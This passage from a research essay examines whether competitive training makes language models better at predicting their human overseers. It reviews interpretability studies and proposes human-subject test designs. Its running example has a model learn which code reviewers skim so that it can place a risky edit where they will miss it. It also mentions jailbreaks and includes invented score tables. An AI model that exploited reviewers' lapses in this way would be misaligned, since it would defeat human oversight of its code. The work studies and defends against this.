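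Part of the shortfall came from Llama's preference for the label A, which was unrelated to the opponent. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower probability when it was labeled B. The preference stayed with the letter when Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels. Competitive training that only removed this preference would raise the model's payoffs, and an observer could easily mistake the improvement for a better understanding of opponents.

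Newer models may have less room for this kind of improvement. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best reply to its own stated belief would have raised the payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

### Carrying a probe from one model to another

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, applied probes trained on base models to their post-trained versions to test whether information that a chat model refuses to give is still present in its activations. They gave three small models the words "This document describes" followed by the name of a country, an occupation, a political figure or an invented person, and saved the activations at the last token. From these activations, the probes predicted the models' answers to questions such as a country's average IQ or an occupation's rate of substance abuse. The base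 models answered directly, while the chat models needed a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals.

Probes fitted on the chat models were the standard for comparison. For Gemma 2 9B, their predictions typically correlated at around 0.7 with the jailbroken answers about occupations, and some correlations exceeded 0.9. On many questions, especially about countries, probes fitted on the base model did about as well when applied unchanged to the chat model. The base-model probes often did much worse for political figures and invented people, although in many of these cases the chat model's own probe also did poorly.

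This is good evidence that some representations keep nearly the same coordinates through ordinary post-training. However, the test was lenient, because correlation ignores any constant shift or change of scale and the reported figures come from the best layer. The test also used information about groups and public figures, not something the model had to infer about one person from their past behavior.

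Shrivastava and Holtzman also argue that the chat models use this information. They asked the models to compare pairs, such as which of two occupations has more women, and built a ranking from the answers. In two examples about occupations, the ranking correlated with the probe's estimates at above 0.7. But a model could answer related questions consistently without using the direction that the probe reads. Showing that the model uses that direction would require changing the activations.

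A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Suppose the base model stores a reviewer's strictness in the first of two numbers and her speed in the second, so a probe for strictness has the weights (1, 0). If training swaps the two numbers, and the later layers swap them back before using them, the model behaves exactly as before, but the old probe now measures her speed. A complete swap is unlikely after brief training, but a partial rotation would also weaken the probe.

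One remedy is to fit a simple map between the two models' activations, using text unrelated to reviewers, and then apply the old probe through the map. The map should be restricted, for example to rotations, because a flexible one could learn some of the inference itself. A more basic check is to fit a new probe on the base model. If that probe finds the information, a failed transfer can't mean that the information is new.

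### What happens to information the reward ignores

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to knowledge that later training does not reward, such as knowledge about code reviewers when a model is trained on Kuhn poker. The researchers pretrained small transformers to predict symbols generated by a hidden process whose state had two parts. The models then had to choose actions, and the correct choice depended on only one part. The researchers measured whether the other part was still readable, whether it still influenced decisions, and how much of the variation in the activations it accounted for.

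After imitation training, the aspects of the ignored part that help predict the next symbol were 98% as readable as before, but the ignored part as a whole had only 15% of its former influence on decisions. In one comparison, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty reached the same reward and kept the full influence. The formula given earlier for the best possible model under such a penalty explains why. When two replies earn the same reward, the factor exp([*R*(*x*,*a*) − *R*(*x*,*b*)]/β) equals 1, so the odds between them stay as they were in the base model, and any knowledge in the base model that affected those odds still affects them.

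Without the penalty, nothing in the objective preserves this influence. The small transformers usually settled on one of the equally rewarded actions and chose it regardless of the information they encoded. In a similar experiment on two Qwen3 base models, existing preferences instead grew ten to twenty times stronger. The information remained in both cases. To erase it, Li and colleagues had to train for ten times as long with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks any parameters that training doesn't maintain. Even that erased only the aspects that help neither to earn reward nor to predict the next symbol.

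In three pairs of released Qwen models, probes could also still read this kind of hidden-state information after post-training. The share of variation that a probe could explain at the best layer changed by at most 0.05. These were small models from one family reading artificial sequences, but the results suggest that a probe could usually still read a model's knowledge of reviewers after poker training, whether or not the model still used it. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence about the source of the model's skill.

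Li and colleagues also show how a probe can miss information that is still there. They shrank one part of a set of activations to 3% of its size and adjusted the later calculation to compensate, so no information was lost. An ordinary linear probe still explained 95% of the variation in that part. A probe with a penalty on large weights, a common safeguard against overfitting, explained only 14%, because reading such a small signal requires large weights.

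Faint information is also slow to recover by further training. When the variation had shrunk two-hundredfold, a new readout learned no faster from the trained network than from an untrained one, even though the information was almost fully readable in principle. For the same reason, light fine-tuning could fail to elicit an ability.

### Comparing features with a crosscoder

A probe finds only the quantity that the experimenter chose in advance. A *crosscoder* searches more broadly, by learning one shared set of features for two models. It describes the activations of both models on the same text as a sum of a few active features:

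*h*_model(*x*) ≈ Σ_k *f*_k(*x*) *d*_k,model + *b*_model

The strength of feature *k* on text *x*, *f*_k(*x*), is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction *d*_k for the feature. To see which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the sizes of the two directions:

relative size = ‖*d*_k,trained‖ / (‖*d*_k,base‖ + ‖*d*_k,trained‖)

A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature. A value near 1 suggests that only the trained model has it.

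Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare two base models with versions trained on the same mathematics data by imitation or by reinforcement learning. Most features were shared. Imitation produced many features that seemed to belong only to the trained model, while reinforcement learning produced very few. A single crosscoder covering the base model and both trained versions gave the same result. If competitive training has similar effects, it will mostly change how the model uses features it already had.

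Shi and colleagues then looked for the features behind the improvement on five tests of science and general knowledge. They took the questions that the base model got wrong and the version trained by reinforcement learning got right, and selected the features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions. Forcing them to a high level made the base models answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the base models had the necessary knowledge but didn't activate it.

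That may be right, but the choice of questions makes almost any disturbance look effective. The base model got all of them wrong and the trained model got all of them right, so a disturbance can only raise the first score or lower the second. A base model that dropped its wrong answer to a four-option question and picked another at random would be right a third of the time. Only a few of the gains are clearly larger than that, and the main results include no comparison with randomly chosen features. Some of the selected features may simply help a model handle the test format, since Qwen3-4B's base model scored 20% on a five-option common-sense test, no better than guessing, while the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 78% before training.

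### How an old feature can look new

The crosscoder can also be misleading. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trace two errors to the penalty that limits the number of active features. The penalty grows with the size of each direction, so it can shrink a weak direction to zero.

Suppose a feature for "she will skim this file" has a true size of 1 in the trained model and 0.1 in the base model. When the feature is active at a strength of 1, the crosscoder chooses the size *d* that minimizes

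(*s* − *d*)² + λ*d*

where *s* is the true size and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best choice is *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. At λ = 0.2, the trained model's direction shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and the base model's from 0.1 to 0. The relative size is now exactly 1, so a feature that training only amplified appears to be new.

The other error occurs when the base model has the same information but the crosscoder represents it with different features. For example, it might use one combined feature for the trained model and separate "long change" and "hurried reader" features for the base model. The combined feature would then also look new.

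To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues calculate what multiple of the feature's direction in the trained model best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the multiple that best fits the trained model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the trained model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the features that had seemed unique to the chat model failed this kind of check. A different method, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch and doesn't penalize size, largely avoided the problem.

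Shi and colleagues used the kind of penalty that causes these errors. Both errors make old features look new, so they may have inflated the count for imitation, but they don't undermine the finding that reinforcement learning added few features. The more serious concern for that finding is that the crosscoder missed some. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with small, deliberately introduced changes in behavior. BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature that controlled the change in at most five of them. A version designed to focus on the differences between models found such a feature in all ten. When the two models were identical, this version gave relative sizes between 0.492 and 0.506, so it didn't produce false differences.

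In one of Kassem and colleagues' experiments, synthetic documents had taught a model some false facts about baking, including that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The version of the model from before this training rejected the claim, but endorsed it when they steered it along the direction of a feature they had found. The claim was made up for the documents, so the earlier model almost certainly didn't already believe it. Similarly, if a direction taken from a competitively trained model makes the base model exploit a reviewer, that doesn't prove the base model already knew how.

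### Changing a belief and measuring the action

An experimenter can test whether a model uses a belief by changing the belief inside the model and checking whether its actions change to match. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports this test for beliefs about a person's preferences. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then learns which one the user prefers. The user gives fixed but hidden weights to price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

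One study compared three versions of Gemma 2 9B: one with no training on the task, one trained to imitate an ideal assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and one trained on the user's actual choices. The version without task training agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations about as often as expected by chance, the Bayes-trained version 84% of the time, and the choice-trained version 69%.

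The researchers averaged the activations from 500 cases in which the user clearly had a preference, such as for cheap flights. They blended this average into the activations of other cases, across 33 tokens and eight layers. The recommendation should change only when the inserted belief makes a different flight the best choice, so they separately scored the cases where it should change and the cases where it shouldn't, and averaged the two scores. A model unaffected by the inserted belief would get 50%. The Bayes-trained model scored 77% and the choice-trained model 52%. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect on the answers.

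The choice-trained model's activations encoded useful beliefs. When a simple program used the decoded beliefs to calculate the best recommendation, agreement with the ideal assistant rose from 69% to 78%. For the Bayes-trained model, the same step added only two percentage points. Beliefs could still be decoded from the Bayes-trained model's upper layers, but changing them there no longer affected the recommendation. A probe alone would have shown neither the gain from calculating recommendations this way nor the lack of effect in the upper layers.

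Tsvilodub and colleagues also swapped beliefs between the two trained models. The choice-trained model's score rose from 52% to 61% when it was given the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, while the Bayes-trained model's score fell from 77% to 61% when it was given the choice-trained model's beliefs. They conclude that the models differed both in the quality of their beliefs and in how they used them. Some of the loss could also come from the models representing beliefs in different coordinates, since each had changed separately during training.

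In the untrained version, even freshly fitted probes found almost no beliefs about the user. This is better evidence of a new representation than a failed transfer would be, because a change of coordinates can't explain it. The information could still have been there in a form that linear probes can't read. But Sobotka and colleagues' base models already had readable estimates of their opponents, and the contrast suggests that whether a model inherits an estimate depends on what is being estimated. Counting an opponent's past moves is much simpler than inferring four hidden weights from a few choices.

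### A protocol for competitive training

None of these experiments compared a base model with a competitively trained one. To do so, an experimenter would fit fresh probes on both models and also carry each probe to the other model. These invented scores show how often the probes distinguish reviewers who skim from reviewers who read everything, where guessing would get 50%:

| Probe fitted on | Activations from | Inherited, same coordinates | Inherited, coordinates moved | Not readable before competition |
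|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 80% | 80% | 51% |
| Base model | Trained model | 78% | 54% | 50% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77% | 55% | 52% |

The last two columns differ clearly only in the first row. If an experimenter fits a probe only on the trained model and it fails on the base model, they can't tell whether training moved an existing representation or created a new one.

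The probes need two controls. The first is to refit the probe after giving each invented reviewer a random label. If the refitted probe scores above 50% on the test cases, some reviewers probably appear in both the fitting and test sets, so the probe can succeed by recognizing them. The second control is a simple predictor that uses only the text of the past reviews. If it identifies skimmers as well as the probe does, the model may have done no inference.

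The checkpoint from the matched non-competitive run should go through the same tests. If skimming becomes readable there too, the cause is something both runs share, such as practice at reasoning. If competitive training began after other post-training, the checkpoint from just before competition needs testing as well.

Finally, the experimenter intervenes on the trained model while it decides where to put a risky edit. They take the base model's average activations for reviewers who skim, subtract its average for reviewers who read everything, and add the difference to the trained model's activations. If the trained model uses the base model's representation of skimming, it should move the edit to a later file when the change is long, but not when the change has only two files, since even a skimmer would read both. Adding a random vector of the same size shows how much of the effect comes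 from disturbing the model.

If the difference taken from the base model shifts the trained model's edits in this way, the trained model is probably using an inherited representation. If the same difference doesn't shift the base model's edits, competitive training probably taught the model to use that representation.

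## Tests with people the model has not met

Even recent studies of competitive training, such as the one by He and colleagues, tend to test models only against other models. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which trains models by self-play on negotiation and other games, reports win rates against GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. To test whether such training improves a model's predictions of its overseers, a developer could save money by having another language model play the overseer, but the result would be hard to interpret.

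### Why a simulated reviewer is not enough

A language model playing a code reviewer learned about reviewers from the same kind of text as the model being evaluated. If reviewers in that text nearly always complain about missing tests, the simulated reviewer will too, and the base model will predict that it does. The prediction succeeds because both models learned the same pattern, even if a particular human reviewer would behave quite differently.

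A simulation can also overstate how well the competitively trained model predicts people. After thousands of games against language models, it may have learned how language models behave, which would help it predict a simulated reviewer but not a real one. So the simulation could exaggerate either inherited or acquired skill, and only a comparison with people would show by how much.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) compared people's preferences between chatbots with GPT-4o's simulations of those people. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four language models and ranked them. GPT-4o then repeated the experiment in each person's place, using a profile of that person. On average, the simulated people ranked the four models in the same order as the real ones. But GPT-4o picked the individual's favorite in only 32% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. Its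 accuracy was 40% when it read the person's actual conversations instead of holding its own. People's own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favorite 69% of the time, which is a rough ceiling for GPT-4o's accuracy.

GPT-4o's rankings also depended more on the order of the models than people's did. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first in its prompt as the best in 45% of trials, and the model listed last in 7%. The people slightly preferred the last position. A model that shared GPT-4o's bias, or had learned to expect it, would predict the simulated person better even if it had no more information about the real one.

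Simulated people are also easier to deal with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative and gave more of their information at the start. When the service agent made a mistake, they tended to adapt without objecting. On a 100-point index of resemblance to people, the best model scored 76, while groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

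The choice of simulator can affect results as much as the training under study. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on similar tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. In the code-review example, the whole gain from competitive training was 8 points.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues used a simple prompt, so better simulators are likely. But an experimenter would still have to test a simulator against real reviewers before relying on it.

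### Sixty people and a negotiating model

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) reports an early test of a self-play model with people. The model was GPT-3.5, trained on a negotiation game called Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only their own values for the items, and nobody can earn more than 10 points. The players exchange messages, and then each privately submits a list of the items they want. If the two lists add up exactly to the shared collection, each player scores the value of their own items. Otherwise both score zero.

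Liao and colleagues varied how competitive the game was by changing the reward:

reward = own points + λ × other player's points

With λ = 0, the game is semi-competitive, because the players want different things but both lose if they fail to agree. With λ = 1, it is fully cooperative, and the highest possible reward is 19. With λ = −1, it is strictly competitive, since one player's gain is the other's loss.

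Liao and colleagues trained the model for up to ten rounds. In each round, they had two copies of the model play 500 games, kept the dialogues in which a player scored above average, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Unlike reinforcement learning, this filtered imitation gives the model no signal from its worse games. In the strictly competitive game, where positive scores were rare, they also kept games that ended in a valid agreement with a score of zero.

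They then invited 60 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to play the semi-competitive and cooperative games against the model, and collected 1,175 dialogues. The workers earned most of their pay from the points they scored, so they had a reason to negotiate seriously.

| | With a copy, before | With a copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
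|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive score | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative score | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive games ending in a deal | 6.8% | 96.4% | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative games ending in a deal | 6.8% | 91.0% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The agreement rates come from the model after ten rounds. The cooperative score of 11.6 is a peak, and scores with people had begun to fall by the tenth round. Still, after practicing only with copies of itself, the model did far better with people than it had before.

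### More deals, but not better ones

Most of the improvement in the semi-competitive game came from reaching deals more often. A failed game scores zero, so dividing the average score by the agreement rate gives the points per deal. With people, the model earned about 6.0 points per deal before training (0.8/0.133) and about 6.4 after (4.9/0.765). At 6.0 points per deal, the higher agreement rate alone would have raised its average score from 0.8 to about 4.6.

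Liao and colleagues reached the same conclusion in a different way. In semi-competitive games with people, the correlation between rounds of training and the model's score was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when they excluded games that ended without a deal. In games between copies of the model, the same exclusion lowered the correlation only from 0.44 to 0.34. The model may have learned to make somewhat better deals with its copies, but this did not carry over to people.

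Before training, the model broke the rules in 14% of semi-competitive games and 56% of cooperative ones, for example by sending a message and a proposal at the same time. After training, it broke them in fewer than 1%. Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4 to check the dialogues between copies. In the semi-competitive game, the share of messages it flagged for misstating the player's values, proposing something impossible or going back on an agreement fell from 27% to 6%.

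They saw no sign that the model had learned high-level strategy or negotiation tactics. Even after training, only 49% of its semi-competitive games with people ended in a deal where neither player could have gained without the other losing.

A comparison with human examples also suggests that the self-play taught little about people. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-3.5 on 300 semi-competitive games between people. Without any self-play, it averaged 4.8 points against the workers, almost the same as after ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play after this fine-tuning raised its score to 5.7. The 300 games could have taught the model something about how people negotiate, but they were also 300 examples of how to finish a game.

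In the strictly competitive game, the model improved only in self-play. It failed to reach a deal in about 95% of preliminary games with people, so Liao and colleagues instead tested it in 100 games against GPT-4 after each training round, and found no improvement. The model had learned to submit the items its *opponent* should receive. Two copies that both do this submit compatible lists and reach a deal. But an ordinary player submits the items they want for themselves, so both lists contain the same items and the deal fails. A model can therefore improve in self-play by learning a convention that does not work with other players.

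The experiment provides little evidence about inherited knowledge, because GPT-3.5 was a chat model that had already gone through post-training, and Liao and colleagues had no base model to compare it with. They also never asked the model to predict what its partner wanted or would do. A score from a live game also depends on both players. In the cooperative game, the untrained model scored 4.6 with people but 0.7 with a copy of itself, partly because helpful people told it what to propose.

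### Newer tests with people

Later studies with people have mostly tested other kinds of training. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played in teams against agents trained by reinforcement learning. The agents won 1 of 90 games on their own and 23 of 90 when a language model did their planning. This difference may show the value of what a language model inherits, but it can't show what competitive training adds, because the language model had no such training.

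The most useful precedent is *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025). It introduced the flight-recommendation task that Tsvilodub and colleagues later used to study beliefs inside a model. The simulated users have 624 different combinations of preferences, all equally common, so a user who likes long, expensive flights is as likely as one who wants short, cheap ones. Gemma 2 9B picked the right one of three flights 37% of the time after one round of feedback, and 37% after five. After Gemma was trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant, the figures were 57% and 76%, compared with 58% and 81% for the ideal assistant.

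Qiu and colleagues then replaced the simulated users with 500 real people. This time the original models did well almost immediately but still didn't improve with feedback, while the fine-tuned models got better from round to round. Qiu and colleagues think the original models did well because most people want similar things, such as cheap flights, and the models' initial predictions already reflected this. That explanation fits a result from the simulated users, where the original Gemma did worse the further a user's preferences were from its initial predictions, but the fine-tuned version did not.

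Comparing results for typical people with results for arbitrary preferences thus separates knowing what people usually want from learning what a particular person wants. Qiu and colleagues trained their models by imitation, without opponents, but the same comparison would work for a competitively trained model.

### Standards that no text contains

To build such a test, an experimenter would recruit code reviewers whose decisions appear nowhere in the models' training data. Half of them would judge a set of code changes by their own standards. The others would each judge the same changes by a private standard that the experimenter draws at random after all training has ended, so the models can't have learned it from text about reviewers. One reviewer's standard might strongly favor short function names, mildly favor few comments, mildly oppose blank lines and ignore the order of the functions.

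People can work with preferences that aren't their own. In *Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration*, Lin, Tomlin and colleagues (2023) had people plan a visit to three places in a city using randomly generated preferences, such as a liking for places with Wi-Fi. Only the person, not the assistant, could see the preferences, which were described in words. The screen also showed a calculated score for how well each proposed plan matched them.

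A test of overseer modeling should leave out that calculation, because if the screen works out the verdict, the model is only predicting a formula. The reviewer should apply the standard herself, so that her verdicts include her lapses, such as missing something in the fifth file because she was skimming. These lapses also limit how well any model can predict her. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, even the ideal assistant did worse with real people than with simulated ones, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated. Showing each reviewer some changes twice would show how consistent she is.

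The experimenter should make each feature as likely to count in favor of a change as against it, and have reviewers approve about half the changes. Then no prior knowledge can raise a model's average accuracy above 50% before it has seen any verdicts. If a model does better than that on the assigned standards, the prompt may have leaked information, or the reviewers' own tastes may have influenced their verdicts.

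Each model would state the probability that the reviewer will approve each of a set of new changes, first before seeing any of the reviewer's verdicts and then after seeing one, four and twelve. Qiu and colleagues ran their tests on a side branch of the conversation so that a model's answers never became part of its later input, and the same precaution would be useful here. The main score would be average surprisal, as in the comparison with the base model.

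Twelve verdicts provide little information. If the standards are as varied as the preferences of the simulated flight customers, identifying one of 624 possibilities takes about 9.3 bits, and twelve yes-or-no verdicts provide at most 12. Even an ideal learner would usually remain unsure of some features, so the experimenter should calculate the ideal learner's expected score and compare the models' scores with that instead of with 100%.

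### What each pattern suggests

These invented results show the share of verdicts that each model predicts correctly:

| Model | Own standards, first contact | Own standards, after 12 verdicts | Assigned standards, first contact | Assigned standards, after 12 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 62% | 68% | 50% | 58% |
| Trained model, if it uses inherited knowledge better | 70% | 75% | 50% | 58% |
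| Trained model, if it learns better from feedback | 62% | 75% | 50% | 70% |

In the second row, the trained model does better when it first meets a reviewer, but only with reviewers who use their own standards. It has no information yet about the individual, and playing cards against copies of itself could hardly have taught it what code reviewers approve. Most likely, competition made the model use inherited knowledge more reliably. Better reading of code could also explain the gain, so the experimenter should again check both the cases where the reviewer was wrong and the model from the matched run.

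In the third row, the trained model is better only after feedback, and the gain is largest for assigned standards. The model must have worked out those standards from the verdicts, so it has become better at inference. However, it may still have inherited its method of inference. Pretraining text contains many examples of people working out what someone else wants, and competition may only have made the model do the same more consistently. A comparison on a fair budget would show whether the base model can reach 70% too.

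Such an ability may be hard to elicit. Qiu and colleagues got little improvement from asking models to reason step by step, describing the flights in numbers, extending the conversation from five rounds to thirty, or using base models. Their successful fine-tuning used 6,240 example conversations, far too many to count as light elicitation.

A trained model could also show both patterns. The test would then estimate the two gains separately, which is more useful than a single score averaged over all reviewers.

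### The same history from a person or a program

A model might get better at inferring a reviewer's standards from verdicts without getting better at modeling people. If it has improved at finding rules in a series of examples, it would predict both reviewers with assigned standards and vending machines more accurately. The experimenter therefore needs to vary whether the model believes it is dealing with a person.

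In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play 60-round games against programs that predict the other player, similar to the hide-and-seek opponents used by Xie and colleagues. Participants were led to think they were playing hide-and-seek with other people in one version and choosing between two slot machines in the other. The programs, choices and feedback were the same in both. Participants finished with an average of 1.8 more wins than losses when they thought they were playing people, and 1.3 more losses than wins when they thought they were playing slot machines.

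One of the opponents was a random sequence that favored one option 65% of the time, which a player can beat without thinking about anyone's mind. Participants did equally well against it in both versions, so they don't seem to have simply tried harder against a supposed human. The analysis included only 26 people, and the loss in the casino version was barely statistically significant. The review *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes another experiment, in which brain regions associated with thinking about other minds were more active when participants believed their partner was human, although the partner's play was identical.

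Researchers can apply the same treatment to language models through their prompts. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) gave models a number-guessing game with prompts that described the opponents as either humans or other AI models. For the overseer test, every checkpoint would receive the same twelve verdicts in two separate conversations, with the prompt attributing them to a reviewer in one and to a program that screens code in the other.

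A base model may already treat the two labels differently, perhaps because it predicts more consistent verdicts from programs, so the important comparison is how much competitive training improves predictions under each label. If the improvement is equal, training probably taught or elicited a general ability to learn from examples. If it is much larger when the verdicts are attributed to a person, training has changed something more specific to how the model deals with people.

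A second control removes the social setting. Each code change becomes a metal part with four measurements, and each verdict becomes a green or red light. The numbers and verdicts come directly from a reviewer's record, including her lapses, so the two sequences are equally difficult. The prompts about the reviewer should also describe each change by its four numbers, so that skill at reading code doesn't affect the comparison. This control works only when the reviewer's standards are assigned. If the standards are her own, the feature names give the model information, because it can guess that she dislikes missing tests but not which measurements turn a light red.

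### Testing every checkpoint blind

In a test of forecasts, the reviewers judge one fixed set of changes and every checkpoint predicts the same verdicts, so the reviewers don't need to interact with the models. The checkpoints should include the models from just before and just after competition, the model from the matched run, and the base model, which may predict people better than a chat model does. A script can give the checkpoints code names, so that the researchers choose the prompts and settle the analysis before they know which is which. A program should also extract the probabilities, because anyone who read the base model's rambling answers would soon recognize it.

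Testing how well a model *acts* on its predictions requires contact with the reviewers, because each model has to prepare changes for them. To hide which chatbot was which, Kirk and colleagues labeled them "Model A" and so on, reassigned the labels for each set of conversations, and randomized the chatbots' positions on the screen. This blinding doesn't remove the effects of style. In their experiment, every extra 100 characters in a chatbot's first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.57. A model could win more approvals by writing longer explanations, without predicting anything about the individual reviewer.

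Reviewers' beliefs about the author also matter. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) paid people to play a number-guessing game against either other people or language models. People chose significantly lower numbers against the models, mainly because more of them chose zero, which is the best choice in game theory if everyone else reasons perfectly. If only some reviewers knew that an AI system had written the changes, their verdicts might differ for that reason alone. All reviewers should get the same accurate description, such as "a person or an AI system may have written each change."

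### How many judgments are enough

Suppose the experimenter wants to distinguish a model that predicts 60% of verdicts from one that predicts 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If each model predicts a separate set of independent verdicts, the number needed for each is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

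*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution for the chosen error rates. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 353 verdicts per model. Detecting the smaller difference between 70% and 78% (140 and 156 correct predictions out of 200) would take about 470 verdicts per model.

Verdicts from the same reviewer aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands her tends to be wrong about her repeatedly. If each reviewer gives *m* verdicts and ρ is the correlation between a model's successes on two verdicts by the same reviewer, the required number of verdicts grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 verdicts per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so each model needs about 1,020 verdicts, from 52 reviewers. At this correlation, the experiment would need at least 35 reviewers per model even if each of them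 judged thousands of changes.

The negotiation experiment has the same problem. Liao and colleagues let workers play up to 40 games in the main phase, and most played all 40, so the 1,175 dialogues contain much less information than the same number of games with different people would.

Fewer verdicts are needed if all the checkpoints predict the same ones, because an unpredictable verdict then affects every model. If two models differ by 10 points and exactly one of them is right in 30% of cases, about 230 shared verdicts are enough to detect the difference, before any adjustment for clustering. The controls need more verdicts. Detecting a 10-point difference between two *gains*, such as the gain with a person's label and the gain with a program's, would take about 700 independent verdicts in each of the four conditions.

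### Consent and debriefing

Before agreeing to take part, reviewers should know that AI systems will try to predict their decisions and that the researchers will look for patterns in their mistakes. If the experiment uses reviews from their jobs, the researchers should ask for separate consent. Kirk and colleagues asked for consent to link people's new answers to their answers from two years earlier, and a reviewer's work history is at least as sensitive.

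Some deception is common in this kind of research. In most of the games Shapira and colleagues studied, people played against a language model with a human name such as "Alice", and nobody told them what it was. In the repeated matrix games, the researchers told participants beforehand that they might face a person or an artificial agent, and debriefed them afterward. Devaine and colleagues worked in a laboratory that banned deceptive instructions. They told participants only that they would play "against four different players" and seated them in a room together, which let them wrongly conclude that their opponents were people.

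The overseer test needs less deception than any of these, because the false labels appear only in the models' prompts. If the experimenter plants faults in some changes, the consent form can say that this may happen without saying which changes are affected, and the code must stay out of any product. At the debriefing, reviewers should learn which changes were faulty, how the experimenter chose the standards assigned to them, and what the models predicted about them. They should also be able to withdraw their data. Their employer should not get the individual results, because a list of the faults a reviewer tends to miss would help anyone who wanted to get bad code past that reviewer.
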